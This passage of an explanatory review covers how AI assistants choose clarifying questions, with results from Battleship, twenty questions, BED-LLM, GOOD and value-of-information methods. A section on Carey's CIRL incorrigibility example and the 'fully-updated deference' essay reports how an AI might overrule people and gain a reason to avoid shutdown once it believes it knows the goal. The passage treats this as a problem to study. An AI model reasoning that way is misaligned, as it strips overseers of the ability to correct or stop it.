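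Their data came from 40 people who saw 18 partly revealed boards, each a 6-by-6 grid with three ships. Each person could ask one question per board, answerable in one word, which produced 605 usable questions. On one board, "At what location is the top left part of the red ship?" had an expected gain of 4.09 bits, compared with 1.45 bits for asking how long the red ship was. A question can provide more than one bit when it has more than two possible answers.

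Information gain alone favors questions that no one would ask. One such question asks for the sum of the red ship's length, ten times the blue ship's length and 100 times the purple ship's length, so that a single number reveals all three. Rothe and colleagues found no correlation between a question's information gain and how often people asked it. They built a model to predict people's questions from information gain, program length and type of answer. Leaving out program length made the predictions much worse, while leaving out information gain made only a small difference. People seem to prefer simple questions, but there is weaker evidence that they also look for the most informative ones.

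Rothe and colleagues wrote a programming language for the game. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) also used such a language, with language models translating questions into it. Grand and colleagues use ordinary Python programs, which are easier for language models to write.

### Choosing questions from a sample

In the version by Grand and colleagues, a captain looks for the ships and a spotter sees the whole board. The captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. The spotter can answer only yes or no, so the captain can't ask for the position of every ship. Fifteen answers provide at most 15 bits, or 8 bits with a 10% error rate, while uncertainty about the board can reach 34 bits, so the captain also has to learn from shots.

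The researchers added three methods to a language model that plays the captain:

1. To choose a question, the program draws a sample of boards that fit what the captain has seen. The language model suggests several questions, and the program runs each one on the sampled boards and chooses the one with the highest expected information gain.
2. To choose a shot, the program picks the tile that is most likely to contain a ship, according to the sampled boards.
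3. To decide between asking and shooting, the program compares the best shot now with the best shot after an answer. It multiplies the expected chance of a hit after the answer by 0.95, because that hit comes later, and asks only if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now.

For example, suppose the best shot has a 40% chance of a hit. A balanced question would raise the best chance to 70% after a "yes" or lower it to 30% after a "no". The average is 50%, which the discount reduces to 47.5%. This is still above 40%, so the captain should ask. The captain first chooses a question by its information gain, then asks it only if the discounted average is higher than the chance of a hit without asking.

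A fairly small sample is enough to score a question. With 500 independently drawn boards, the estimated share of "yes" answers for a balanced question would typically be off by about two percentage points. Splitting the boards 52–48 instead of 50–50 reduces the information gained by less than 0.002 bits. But a fixed sample soon runs out, because after ten balanced questions, all answered correctly, only about one board in 1,000 would still fit the answers. Grand and colleagues therefore update the weights of the boards after each answer and resample them every turn.

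### How people and models played

Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs and took turns as captain and spotter. Pairs that asked more questions tended to find the ships more efficiently. Spotters answered correctly 92.5% of the time, and some errors came from vague questions. When one captain asked whether the red ship was close to the green one, the spotter said no, but the researchers who checked the answers all said yes. A fixed error rate is only an approximation, because some questions are easier to misunderstand than others.

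The researchers also had three language models play the captain on the same 18 boards. The targeting score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship tiles hit.

| Model | Targeting score alone | With all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout (small) | 0.367 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o (large) | 0.450 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 (large, trained to reason) | 0.716 | Not tested because of the expense |

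With the three methods, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. It also beat unaided GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost.

Choosing better questions helped much less than having the program also work out where to shoot. When Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o chose questions on their own, they could already have worked out the answers to 18.5% and 14.6% of them, respectively. The selection method almost eliminated such questions and raised the information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. The best result was 94% of the 0.531 bits possible with a 10% error rate. But when the models still chose their own shots, the better questions raised their targeting scores by only 0.021 to 0.026, because the models did not use the extra information well.

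People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The two weaker models asked 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. The third method made both weaker models spread their questions out more. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from the methods for choosing questions and shots, which suggests that it already did something similar. Stronger models released since then may need even less help.

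The approach also worked in *Guess Who?*, a game in which players identify a character by asking about features such as hair and clothing. The methods for choosing questions and making guesses raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 90% and Llama-4-Scout's from 30% to 72%.

Both games have clear rules about which worlds are possible, so the researchers could write a program to sample those worlds. They suggest that an agent in other settings might first have to learn a model of the possible worlds.

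## What changes when the goals cannot be listed?

Unlike the possible boards in Battleship, what a principal might mean by "help me plan my mother's birthday" follows no fixed rules. The assistant can get candidate interpretations from a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this by requesting up to a fixed number of them. But the assistant can't check whether the list is complete.

The best question then depends on which candidates the assistant has thought of. If they are all restaurants, it might ask about the mother's favorite food. If they are all parties at home, it might ask how many guests to expect. Neither question helps much if she would rather go hiking with one friend.

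The assistant also lacks trustworthy starting probabilities. It could estimate them by counting how often a language model produces each candidate, but such counts can be misleading. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the answers to two earlier questions. Most replies were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, although many other people fitted equally well.

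### Missing goals and the value of a question

Suppose a principal asks for a summary of the year's sales. The assistant thinks of a report for the board, a handout for a meeting and a copy for the archive, all of which should be PDFs. The right format is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 0. The assistant therefore calculates that a PDF is certain to be right, that its expected regret is 0, and that asking about the format is worth nothing.

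Now suppose the assistant reserves a probability of 0.3 for goals it hasn't thought of that need another format. Sending a PDF is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the principal's answer reveals the right format and the assistant can produce it, the outcome is worth 10. The question is therefore worth up to 3, although nothing about the principal has changed.

Without a reserve, later evidence can't raise the probability of a missing goal, because under Bayes' rule a goal that starts at 0 stays at 0. Rescaling can even give a high probability to a goal that explains the evidence poorly. Suppose the principal mentions wanting to sort the figures by region, and that remark might have a likelihood of 0.02 if the summary is for the board and 0.001 if it is for the meeting or the archive. All three goals explain the remark poorly, but after rescaling, the board report has a probability of 0.91. If the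 assistant had reserved 0.3 for unlisted goals and given the remark a likelihood of 0.2 under them, the reserve would have risen to 0.92, showing that the assistant needed new candidates.

Both of those numbers are hard to justify. The likelihood is a guess about goals that the assistant has not thought of. The size of the reserve can be set with the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies to a different problem. The method takes a set of independent samples and uses the share whose value appears exactly once to estimate the probability that the next sample will be new. If 6 of 20 earlier requests for a summary had a purpose that no other request shared, the assistant would reserve a probability of 0.3.

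The estimate works for past requests if the new request comes from the same kind of principal. It is less useful for candidates sampled from a language model, because it then estimates how often the model would produce something new. If the model keeps producing van Gogh, the estimate will be low no matter how many people the model leaves out.

### Open and closed questions

A closed question asks the principal to choose among answers the assistant already has in mind. An open question, such as "What will you use the summary for?", lets the principal give an answer the assistant hadn't considered, but it usually takes more effort because the principal has to compose a reply.

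In the sales example, suppose a closed question carries a penalty of 0.5 and an open one carries a penalty of 1. If the principal rejects a PDF, the assistant can guess the right format half the time.

| Plan | Expected gain | Expected query cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a PDF without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask "Is a PDF all right?" and guess after a "no" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask "Which format do you need?" | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
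| Ask "Is a PDF all right?" and ask which format after a "no" | 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The last plan is best because the principal has to answer the open question only three times in ten. If the reserve is above 0.5, starting with the open question is better. So an assistant should begin by confirming its best guess if it trusts its list, and with an open question otherwise.

This calculation was easy because the assistant knew what kind of answer to expect. To score a question before asking it, the assistant generally has to consider the possible answers and how each would change its belief. This is harder for an open question like "What does your mother enjoy?" than for a yes-or-no question, because the possible replies are too many to list.

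*CLAIM* (2026) describes a way to score questions about open-ended requests by simulating the reply. Several language models first answer the user's request as it stands, and the program groups their answers by meaning and calculates the entropy. For each possible question, it then adds a simulated reply and has the models answer again. It selects the question that reduces entropy the most. However, the simulated reply can contain only what a language model would generate, so the score probably doesn't capture the benefit of an unexpected reply.

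A fall in entropy can also be the wrong measure of an answer's value. Suppose the assistant is considering two equally likely parties, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It asks an open question and learns that the mother hates parties, so it replaces both candidates with four equally likely outings, which is 2 bits. By this measure the answer was worth −1 bit, even though it saved the assistant from planning a party. If the assistant's original candidates had included the outings, the same answer could have reduced the entropy.

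After each reply, the assistant still has to work out which goals the reply supports. *GuessingGame* (2025) presents two ways to do this in a guessing game without a list of objects. In the first, a language model rates the relevance of each concept after every answer, and the program turns the ratings into a belief. The second uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to remove concepts that conflict with the answer.

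Interpretations of open-ended language can be wrong, so *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a softer update. An answer gets a likelihood of 0.98 under candidates that predict it, 0.02 under candidates that predict the opposite, and 0.5 where the question doesn't clearly apply. One misunderstanding therefore divides the true candidate's odds relative to a rival by 49, and a later answer that fits only the true candidate restores them.

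### BED-LLM: choosing questions from a changing sample

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, still calculates information gain but builds a new list of candidates at every turn. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the field that grew out of Lindley's work. In their version of twenty questions, the program is told only that the answer is an animal, a celebrity or a thing.

The program prompts a language model for a list of varied candidates that fit the earlier answers. Requesting them together lets the model avoid repeats, which it can't do across 200 separate requests. The program aims for at least 15 candidates.

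Next, the program checks each candidate. For every earlier question, the model estimates how probable the actual answer would be if the candidate were correct. The program discards the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. This check is necessary because language models lose track of earlier answers. In one game, earlier answers had established that the person was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Candidates that pass stay on the list until an answer contradicts them, and the program prompts the model for more if too few remain.

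All surviving candidates get the same probability. This is a deliberate choice, because the model's own probabilities are so overconfident.

The language model then proposes 15 questions that would divide the list into roughly equal parts. For each question x, the program calculates

EIG(x) ≈ H(average answer distribution) − average of H(answer distribution for each candidate)

As in the Battleship formula, the second term removes uncertainty that has nothing to do with the goal. Here, this term is high when even someone who knew the right candidate could not predict the answer. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the person is a man born in the 20th century and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley.

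| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal reveals almost nothing about who the person is, because even knowing that he is Hugh Laurie wouldn't settle which kind of metal he prefers. It looks almost as good as the question about Europe if the program considers only how evenly the answers split. Earlier methods overrated such questions because they assumed that each candidate determines the answer.

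The program could instead measure uncertainty about the candidates directly, by having the model estimate their probabilities after each possible answer. This is harder, especially when a candidate is a paragraph of text, because the same goal can be worded in countless ways, while a yes-or-no answer has only two possible values. In a test with 100 animals, the direct approach was less accurate than BED-LLM and took over 41 hours, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

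Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. Another copy of the same model answered the questions. The table shows the six models' average success rate after 20 questions.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes each question directly | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Model reasons before writing each question | 44% | 41% | 34% |
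| Program chooses the most even split | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM without checking candidates | 33% | 29% | 18% |

Without the check on candidates, the program did no better overall than a model that wrote its own questions. Calculating information gain carefully helps little if the list contains candidates that earlier answers have ruled out. The choice of question mattered too, since success fell sharply when the language model picked from the same 15 questions by its own judgment.

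The method did worst on "things", the least restricted category. It makes no allowance for candidates that the model didn't produce, but it has a useful check. When only one candidate is left, the program has to ask "Is it this?", which uses one of the 20 questions. If the answer is no, it looks for other candidates.

A longer list may not solve the problem. In one game, the ranking of five questions was the same with 10 candidates as with 85. That result favors the shorter list, which takes less compute, but all 85 candidates came from the same language model. If the model tends to leave out certain candidates, a larger sample will probably leave them out too.

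The models in these tests date from 2024. Newer ones may gain less from the method, as GPT-5 did in Battleship. BED-LLM also took more than five times as long as letting the model write its own questions.

A second experiment moved from guessing an animal to a harder task, learning someone's taste in films. The goal was a paragraph describing that taste, based on real ratings from one of 200 people. A language model played that person and answered five multiple-choice questions. The last option was always "none of the above", so the simulated person could reject the whole list but not say what was missing. The program then recommended ten films, and the simulated person rated them.

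BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that wrote its own questions, although the advantage was smaller than in the guessing game. The advantage was clearest when one model asked the questions and a different one answered them. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement. Choudhury and colleagues point out that this rule could lead a film adviser to ask about people's favorite ice cream flavors, which are hard to predict.

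### GOOD: goals that change during a conversation

BED-LLM assumes that the principal has one fixed goal, even if it isn't on the list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its example is a person who wants to buy ingredients for a cake, later decides on a vanilla cake for 12, and then mentions that it can't contain dairy.

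Ma and colleagues call this situation an open-universe assistance game. In an ordinary assistance game, the person has one hidden goal from a known set. Here the person has a set of goals whose size and contents can change, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. Finding the best strategy is intractable, so they propose an approximation called GOOD ("goals from open-ended dialogue"), which they don't claim is optimal.

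Each candidate in GOOD is a short list of goals in ordinary language, such as "vanilla cake, serves 12, no dairy". After each exchange, a language model proposes new lists, which may include goals the person has only hinted at, and removes lists that have become irrelevant, unreasonable or unsafe. One entry, "Baseline", always remains. It stands for an undefined "other" goal, and the assistant can choose it when no other list seems likely. It has the same purpose as the 0.3 reserve in the sales example, but has no fixed probability.

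GOOD can rank the lists by prompting a language model for the most likely one or by running a tournament. In each tournament comparison, the model receives the conversation and two lists, and picks the list that better represents what the person wants. The program runs 30% of the possible comparisons, or about 14 for ten lists.

The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both lists are equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. With α as the win points plus 1 and β as the loss points plus 1, the program treats the list's true win rate as a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate:

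mean = α ÷ (α + β)

variance = αβ ÷ ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

The assistant acts on a list if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. A list with two wins and no losses has a mean of 5/6, or 0.83, which is too low. A third win raises the mean to 7/8, or 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, so the assistant can act. If the list has one loss, it needs eight wins before the assistant can act on it.

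These scores are not probabilities that a list is correct. A wrong list can win every comparison if the other lists are worse, and two lists can both score above 0.85. The assistant therefore can't use the scores directly to calculate the value of a question. Instead, it uses another prompt to decide whether to act or talk, given the lists that passed and those that didn't. If it talks, it chooses a topic and asks one open question about it.

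Ma and colleagues tested the tournament ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates always included the right answer, the tournament ranked it first every time, while simpler prompts did so 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model generated ten candidates itself, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The most likely reason for the drop is that the right answer was missing from the model's candidates, since the tournament made no mistakes when it was present, but the test doesn't show how often this happened.

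The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. A language model played the person, following a written profile. One shopper was a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who liked lemon drizzle cake. The comparison assistants used the whole conversation or a summary of it, without an explicit list of goals.

In every area, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the comparison assistants on the final task, though it cost somewhat more per round. This evidence is weaker because GOOD had seven versions and each comparison assistant had only one. The differences were smaller in shopping, where many carts can suit the same profile.

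Human raters also judged a smaller set of results, and gave these average scores:

| What people rated | Whole conversation, no goal list | GOOD with tournament | GOOD with simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping carts | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| Robot's actions | 44% | 63% | 62% |
| Shopping conversations | 69% | 76% | 72% |
| Robot conversations | 67% | 87% | 89% |

Both versions of GOOD scored higher than the assistant without a goal list, but the tournament had no consistent advantage over the simple prompt. The benefit seems to come from keeping a list of goals rather than from ranking it carefully. Some of it may also come from the extra rounds of conversation GOOD usually took, since the scores included no penalty for using more of the person's time. The raters compared the results with a written profile rather than judging help they had received themselves.

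### When an assistant is sure of the wrong thing

An assistant that is certain about the principal's goal has no reason to ask. This is appropriate if the assistant is right, but if its model is wrong, more information may not help.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a programming error. CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game. A person is equally likely to want either of two things, represented by θ = 0 and θ = 1. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The person can recommend an action, but the assistant decides.

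The programmers have given the assistant the correct formula with probability 0.9. Otherwise the formula has a sign error, and the assistant calculates that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is 2 or 54, so the risky action seems better than the safe one whatever θ is. The assistant ignores the person's recommendation, and in the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even with the best possible results in the other cases, the average is −1.05.

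The error also removes the value of asking. For an assistant with the correct formula, learning θ would raise the expected value from 1 to 1.5, so a question is worth 0.5. The faulty assistant is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that gives θ its meaning. It values the question at 0 because the risky action seems best under both answers.

Earlier theorems by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others showed that an assistant with the correct belief about the person's goal never does worse on average by overruling the person. Carey replies that this guarantee no longer holds if the formula or the starting probabilities are wrong. Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the assistant follows orders for a while, then checks how well its model predicts them. This check could reveal that a list of goals is incomplete, just as the remark about sorting by region fitted none of the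 three candidates. But Carey argues that it catches only some kinds of error.

Another option is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the assistant's beliefs. In Carey's example, the person can shut the assistant down after it chooses the risky action but before any harm occurs. An assistant that decides for itself whether to obey will continue if its formula is wrong. If the programmers have made it obey, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the assistant does something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. This works only if the assistant can't avoid the point at which it would receive the order. The equivalent rule for questions would require the assistant to confirm before every irreversible action. The principal would have to answer even when the assistant was right, but the rule would still apply when the assistant saw no point in asking.

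The essay *updated deference* makes a related argument about highly capable AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the essay as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's research center at Berkeley, which developed assistance games.

Suppose an AI considers three very different goals equally likely, and believes people know which is right. A compromise between the goals is worth 5. Letting people pursue the right goal themselves is worth 7, so the AI should defer to them if those are its only options. But it could also watch people, learn which goal is right, and pursue that goal more effectively than they can, for a value of 10. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach this point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched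 off.

If the AI learned the right goal, this might be harmless. But according to the essay, nobody knows how to write starting assumptions that would reliably lead it there. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI has a reason to ask which color that is, because it isn't sure, but no reason to ask whether people want paperclips, because every goal it considers involves them. The sales assistant made the same mistake with PDFs.

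The essay considers several ways to keep the AI deferring to people. One is to make it believe that it can't learn the goal by watching them, but then it would have to believe that their behavior is unrelated to the right goal, which removes the reason to defer. Another is to make people's behavior fit all the remaining goals equally well, but then some course of action is good under all of those goals, and the AI could probably carry it out better than people could. The essay suggests that the AI might need to believe that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, and leaves open how to build such a belief.

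Open-universe assistance games offer a partial answer. If goals can change, old evidence becomes less reliable, so a question can become useful again even after the assistant was certain of the goal. The placeholder for other goals also keeps the list from ever being formally complete. But both features depend on the assistant's model of how goals change and which goals might be missing, and that model can be wrong too.

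### When the question shapes the goal

So far, the principal has had a goal that the assistant needed to discover, even if the goal later changed. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when someone asks for it. Their answer can then depend on how the question is asked.

In a study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets:

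- Bet A had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- Bet B had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose one to play, about half picked each. When they named their lowest selling price for each bet, 88% asked more for B. Even among those who had chosen A, 87% put a higher price on B. An assistant would conclude that these gamblers preferred A if it asked them to choose, but B if it asked them for prices.

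Slovic explains this partly by compatibility. Asking people for a price draws their attention to the amounts of money in the bets, while asking them to choose leads them to give more weight to the chance of winning. In another experiment, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. An assistant planning a trip could run into the same problem if it asks one principal to choose between two hotels and asks another how much extra the better hotel would be worth.

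The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain these reversals away. They tested 13 possible explanations, including that people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained. Later studies did eliminate them in markets where people made repeated decisions, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. So people may develop stable preferences about things they buy every week, but they rarely get that much practice at planning a wedding or choosing a medical treatment.

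Mellers, Weber and colleagues take a position between the two sides in *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences*. They argue that people's underlying values can stay the same even though their rankings of gambles and apartments change with the form of the question. If so, an assistant could include the form of the question in its likelihood, and give less weight to money when interpreting an answer about price. But if the values themselves form during questioning, the assistant may have no earlier goal to recover.

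The proof that a free answer never hurts on average doesn't cover these cases. The assistant may be trying to satisfy different preferences before and after the question, so it can't simply subtract one expected value from the other.

That doesn't mean it should avoid asking. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who survey the public about environmental policy should act less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help build something that can be defended. They recommend breaking a complex choice into parts and asking people to consider each one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean similarly argues that doctors help form a patient's preferences when they explain the options, and that they should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. The idea has since spread to law and marketing, according to the summary of a 2006 book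 edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also called *The Construction of Preference*.

An assistant could follow this advice by asking about an important choice in two different ways and pointing out any conflict between the answers. Ma and colleagues cite Slovic's work as a reason to let goals change during a conversation. But the simulated people in their experiments, like the film viewers in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, follow profiles written in advance, so neither set of experiments can show whether an assistant's questions would change what a real person wants.

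## Can language models work out what a question is worth?

To work out what a question is worth, an assistant needs a list of possible goals with probabilities, a prediction of how the principal would answer under each goal, and a score for each action it might take afterwards. When goals and answers are in ordinary language, a language model is often the only practical source of these estimates. Several methods prompt a model for them during the conversation, without extra training, and these methods can only be as good as the estimates they get.

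### Questions that reduce uncertainty

Earlier methods tried only to reduce uncertainty. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had a language model propose several yes-or-no questions and, for each one, sort the remaining possibilities by whether they would make the answer yes or no. The model then proposed follow-up questions for each answer, building a tree up to three questions deep. The program scored every question by its information gain, with an extra penalty for uneven splits, and asked the opening question whose branches had the highest average total score.

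This raised five language models' success rates in guessing games, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting by an average of 38.1%, relative to the same models writing their own questions. With GPT-4, success in troubleshooting rose from 43.7% to 67.3% when the program had the full list of possible faults, but only from 38.4% to 43.5% when the model had to produce the list. The tree covers more steps ahead than one-step selection, but it treats every wrong diagnosis as equally bad and applies no penalty for asking questions.

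In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) look only one question ahead but sample whole solutions instead of working from a given list. In an animal-guessing game, the model listed 20 animals that fitted the earlier answers and proposed five questions, and the program chose the question that split the animals most evenly. The program did better treating all 20 as equally likely than using the model's own probabilities, which favored some animals for no good reason.

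They also applied the method to programming, where a computer can work out the answers exactly. Suppose a principal wants a function that rounds prices to whole euros. Half of the candidate programs round 2.50 up to 3, and the other half round it to the nearest even number, which is 2. All of them round 2.30 to 2, so asking the principal about 2.30 eliminates no candidates, while asking about 2.50 eliminates half. The assistant learns this by running the programs, so no language model has to guess their outputs.

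After four such questions, the models wrote correct programs more often than after four questions they chose on their own. The advantage was smaller for more capable models. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty for asking questions in their formula, but keep it constant in the experiments and leave open when the assistant should stop asking.

### Why confidence thresholds need retuning

A confidence threshold is a simple way to decide when to stop asking questions, but the right threshold depends on the stakes and the penalty for each question. Dong and colleagues tested thresholds of 50%, 70% and 90% with GPT-4.1 on a shopping task. The 90% threshold worked best when the penalty was 0.01 points per question, and the 70% threshold when it was 0.05.

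A threshold tuned for one model may not even work for another on the same task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned a threshold for answering ambiguous questions, on a scale from 0 (all interpretations are equally likely) to 1 (one interpretation is certain). They tuned it separately for a setting in which the assistant's first answer was final and for one in which the user could correct it.

| Model | Best threshold, first answer final | Best threshold, user can correct |
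|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.45 |

An assistant that can be corrected should need less certainty before it answers. When correction was possible, the best certainty threshold for answering fell for two of the models, as expected, but rose sharply for the third. Some of this may be chance, since several thresholds can perform almost equally well. Either way, a developer could not have predicted one model's best threshold from another's.

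### From a belief to a decision

Dong and colleagues replace the threshold with a calculation of the value of information. The developer supplies a list of possible actions, the value of each action under each hypothesis, the cost of a question and a maximum number of questions. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The language model reads the request and gives each hypothesis a probability.
2. The model writes a few candidate questions, each with a short list of possible answers. In the guessing games it writes five yes-or-no questions.
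3. The program calculates the expected value of every action under the current belief and keeps the highest. This is the value of acting now.
4. For each candidate question, the model predicts how a principal with each hypothesis would answer. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each answer.
5. The program adds the question and one simulated answer to the conversation, and the model estimates the probabilities of the hypotheses again. The program finds the value of the best action under this new belief, repeats the step for the other answers, and takes the average.
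6. From this average, the program subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. The result is the question's net value.
7. If no question has a positive net value, the program takes the best action. Otherwise it asks the best question, updates the belief with the real answer, and returns to step 2, unless it has reached the maximum number of questions.

Two of the paper's sample games show how this differs from a 90% confidence threshold. In both, each question took 0.05 points off the score. In the first, naming the right animal earned 1 point. After eight answers, the model gave "alpaca" a probability of only 55%, but another question was worth just 0.05 points, so the program stopped and guessed correctly. With the threshold, it would have asked nine more questions and made the same guess.

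In the second game, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 points. After nine answers, the model was 90% confident in irritable bowel syndrome, so the threshold would have ended the conversation with a wrong diagnosis. But another question was still worth 0.70, so the program continued to the thirteenth question and correctly diagnosed constipation.

### Where the calculation won and lost

Dong and colleagues tested the algorithm on four types of task with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

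- guessing one of 100 animals, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing five earlier choices
- buying a product in a simulated online shop, after the researchers had removed details such as size or color from the request.

The alternatives were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it felt unsure, and using a confidence threshold. The researchers tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and the table shows the best result from any alternative. All scores subtract the penalty for asking questions. The first score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis.

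| Task and model | Value of information, cost 0.01 | Best alternative, cost 0.01 | Value of information, cost 0.05 | Best alternative, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnosis, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Animals and diagnosis, Gemini | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
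| Shopping, Gemini | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The comparison puts the new method at a disadvantage because each alternative had the benefit of hindsight. A developer choosing a threshold in advance would usually do worse than the best one in the table. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned the same reward by asking an average of 1.5 well-chosen questions as it did by asking four every time.

Some of the gain came from asking better questions rather than from stopping at the right time. Gemini diagnosed 30% of patients correctly after ten questions of its own, and 55% after an average of 7.6 questions chosen by their value.

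Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, presumably counting the three small shortfalls in the table as ties. The two clear losses came in a separate test of Gemini on animals and diagnosis, with higher penalties per question. The method scored 0.90 points below the best alternative at a penalty of 0.10, and 0.96 below it at 0.20, where asking nothing was best.

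The separate test also covers a cost of 0.05, where the method leads by 1.36 points, compared with 0.26 for the same setting in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, although the method leads in both tests.

Even with one-step selection, an assistant with accurate estimates of its questions' value should not, on average, do worse than one that asks nothing. An assistant that does worse when questions carry a high penalty has probably overrated them.

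Step 5 is a likely source of the error. The model re-estimates the probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule, so its possible new beliefs may not average out to its current one. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that its principal wants to go to Lisbon rather than Oslo, and that the right city is worth 10. A question with two equally likely answers would move its confidence in Lisbon to 90% or 30%. The expected value rises from 6 to 8, so the question is worth 2. If an overconfident model instead moves to 95% or 10%, the expected value appears to be 9.25 and the question seems worth 3.25. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 3, the assistant would ask when it should act.

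Dong and colleagues compared the probability the models assigned to their top guess with how often that guess was right. The two agreed reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases, where the stakes were ten times higher.

### Acting first and being corrected

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, works without a fixed list of goals or actions. In their question-answering experiments, a language model proposes five interpretations of the request and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. The program then rescales the ratings into weights that add up to 1.

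The model also proposes five questions and simulates one reply to each under each interpretation, which makes 25 short conversations. After each simulated reply, the program updates the weights, and the model writes a new answer and scores it against the interpretations. The program asks the best question if that question's value, minus the penalty for asking, is higher than the value of answering now.

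The value of answering now depends on what happens next. If the user can correct a wrong answer, the program estimates it as

value of acting ≈ R + (1 − w_max) × Σ_n w_n × (R_n − C_n)

R is the expected score of the answer, minus a penalty for reading it. The weight of interpretation n is w_n, and R_n is the expected score of a second answer if a user with that interpretation corrects the first. C_n is the penalty for writing the correction. The highest weight is w_max, and 1 − w_max is a rough estimate of the chance that the user will need to correct the first answer.

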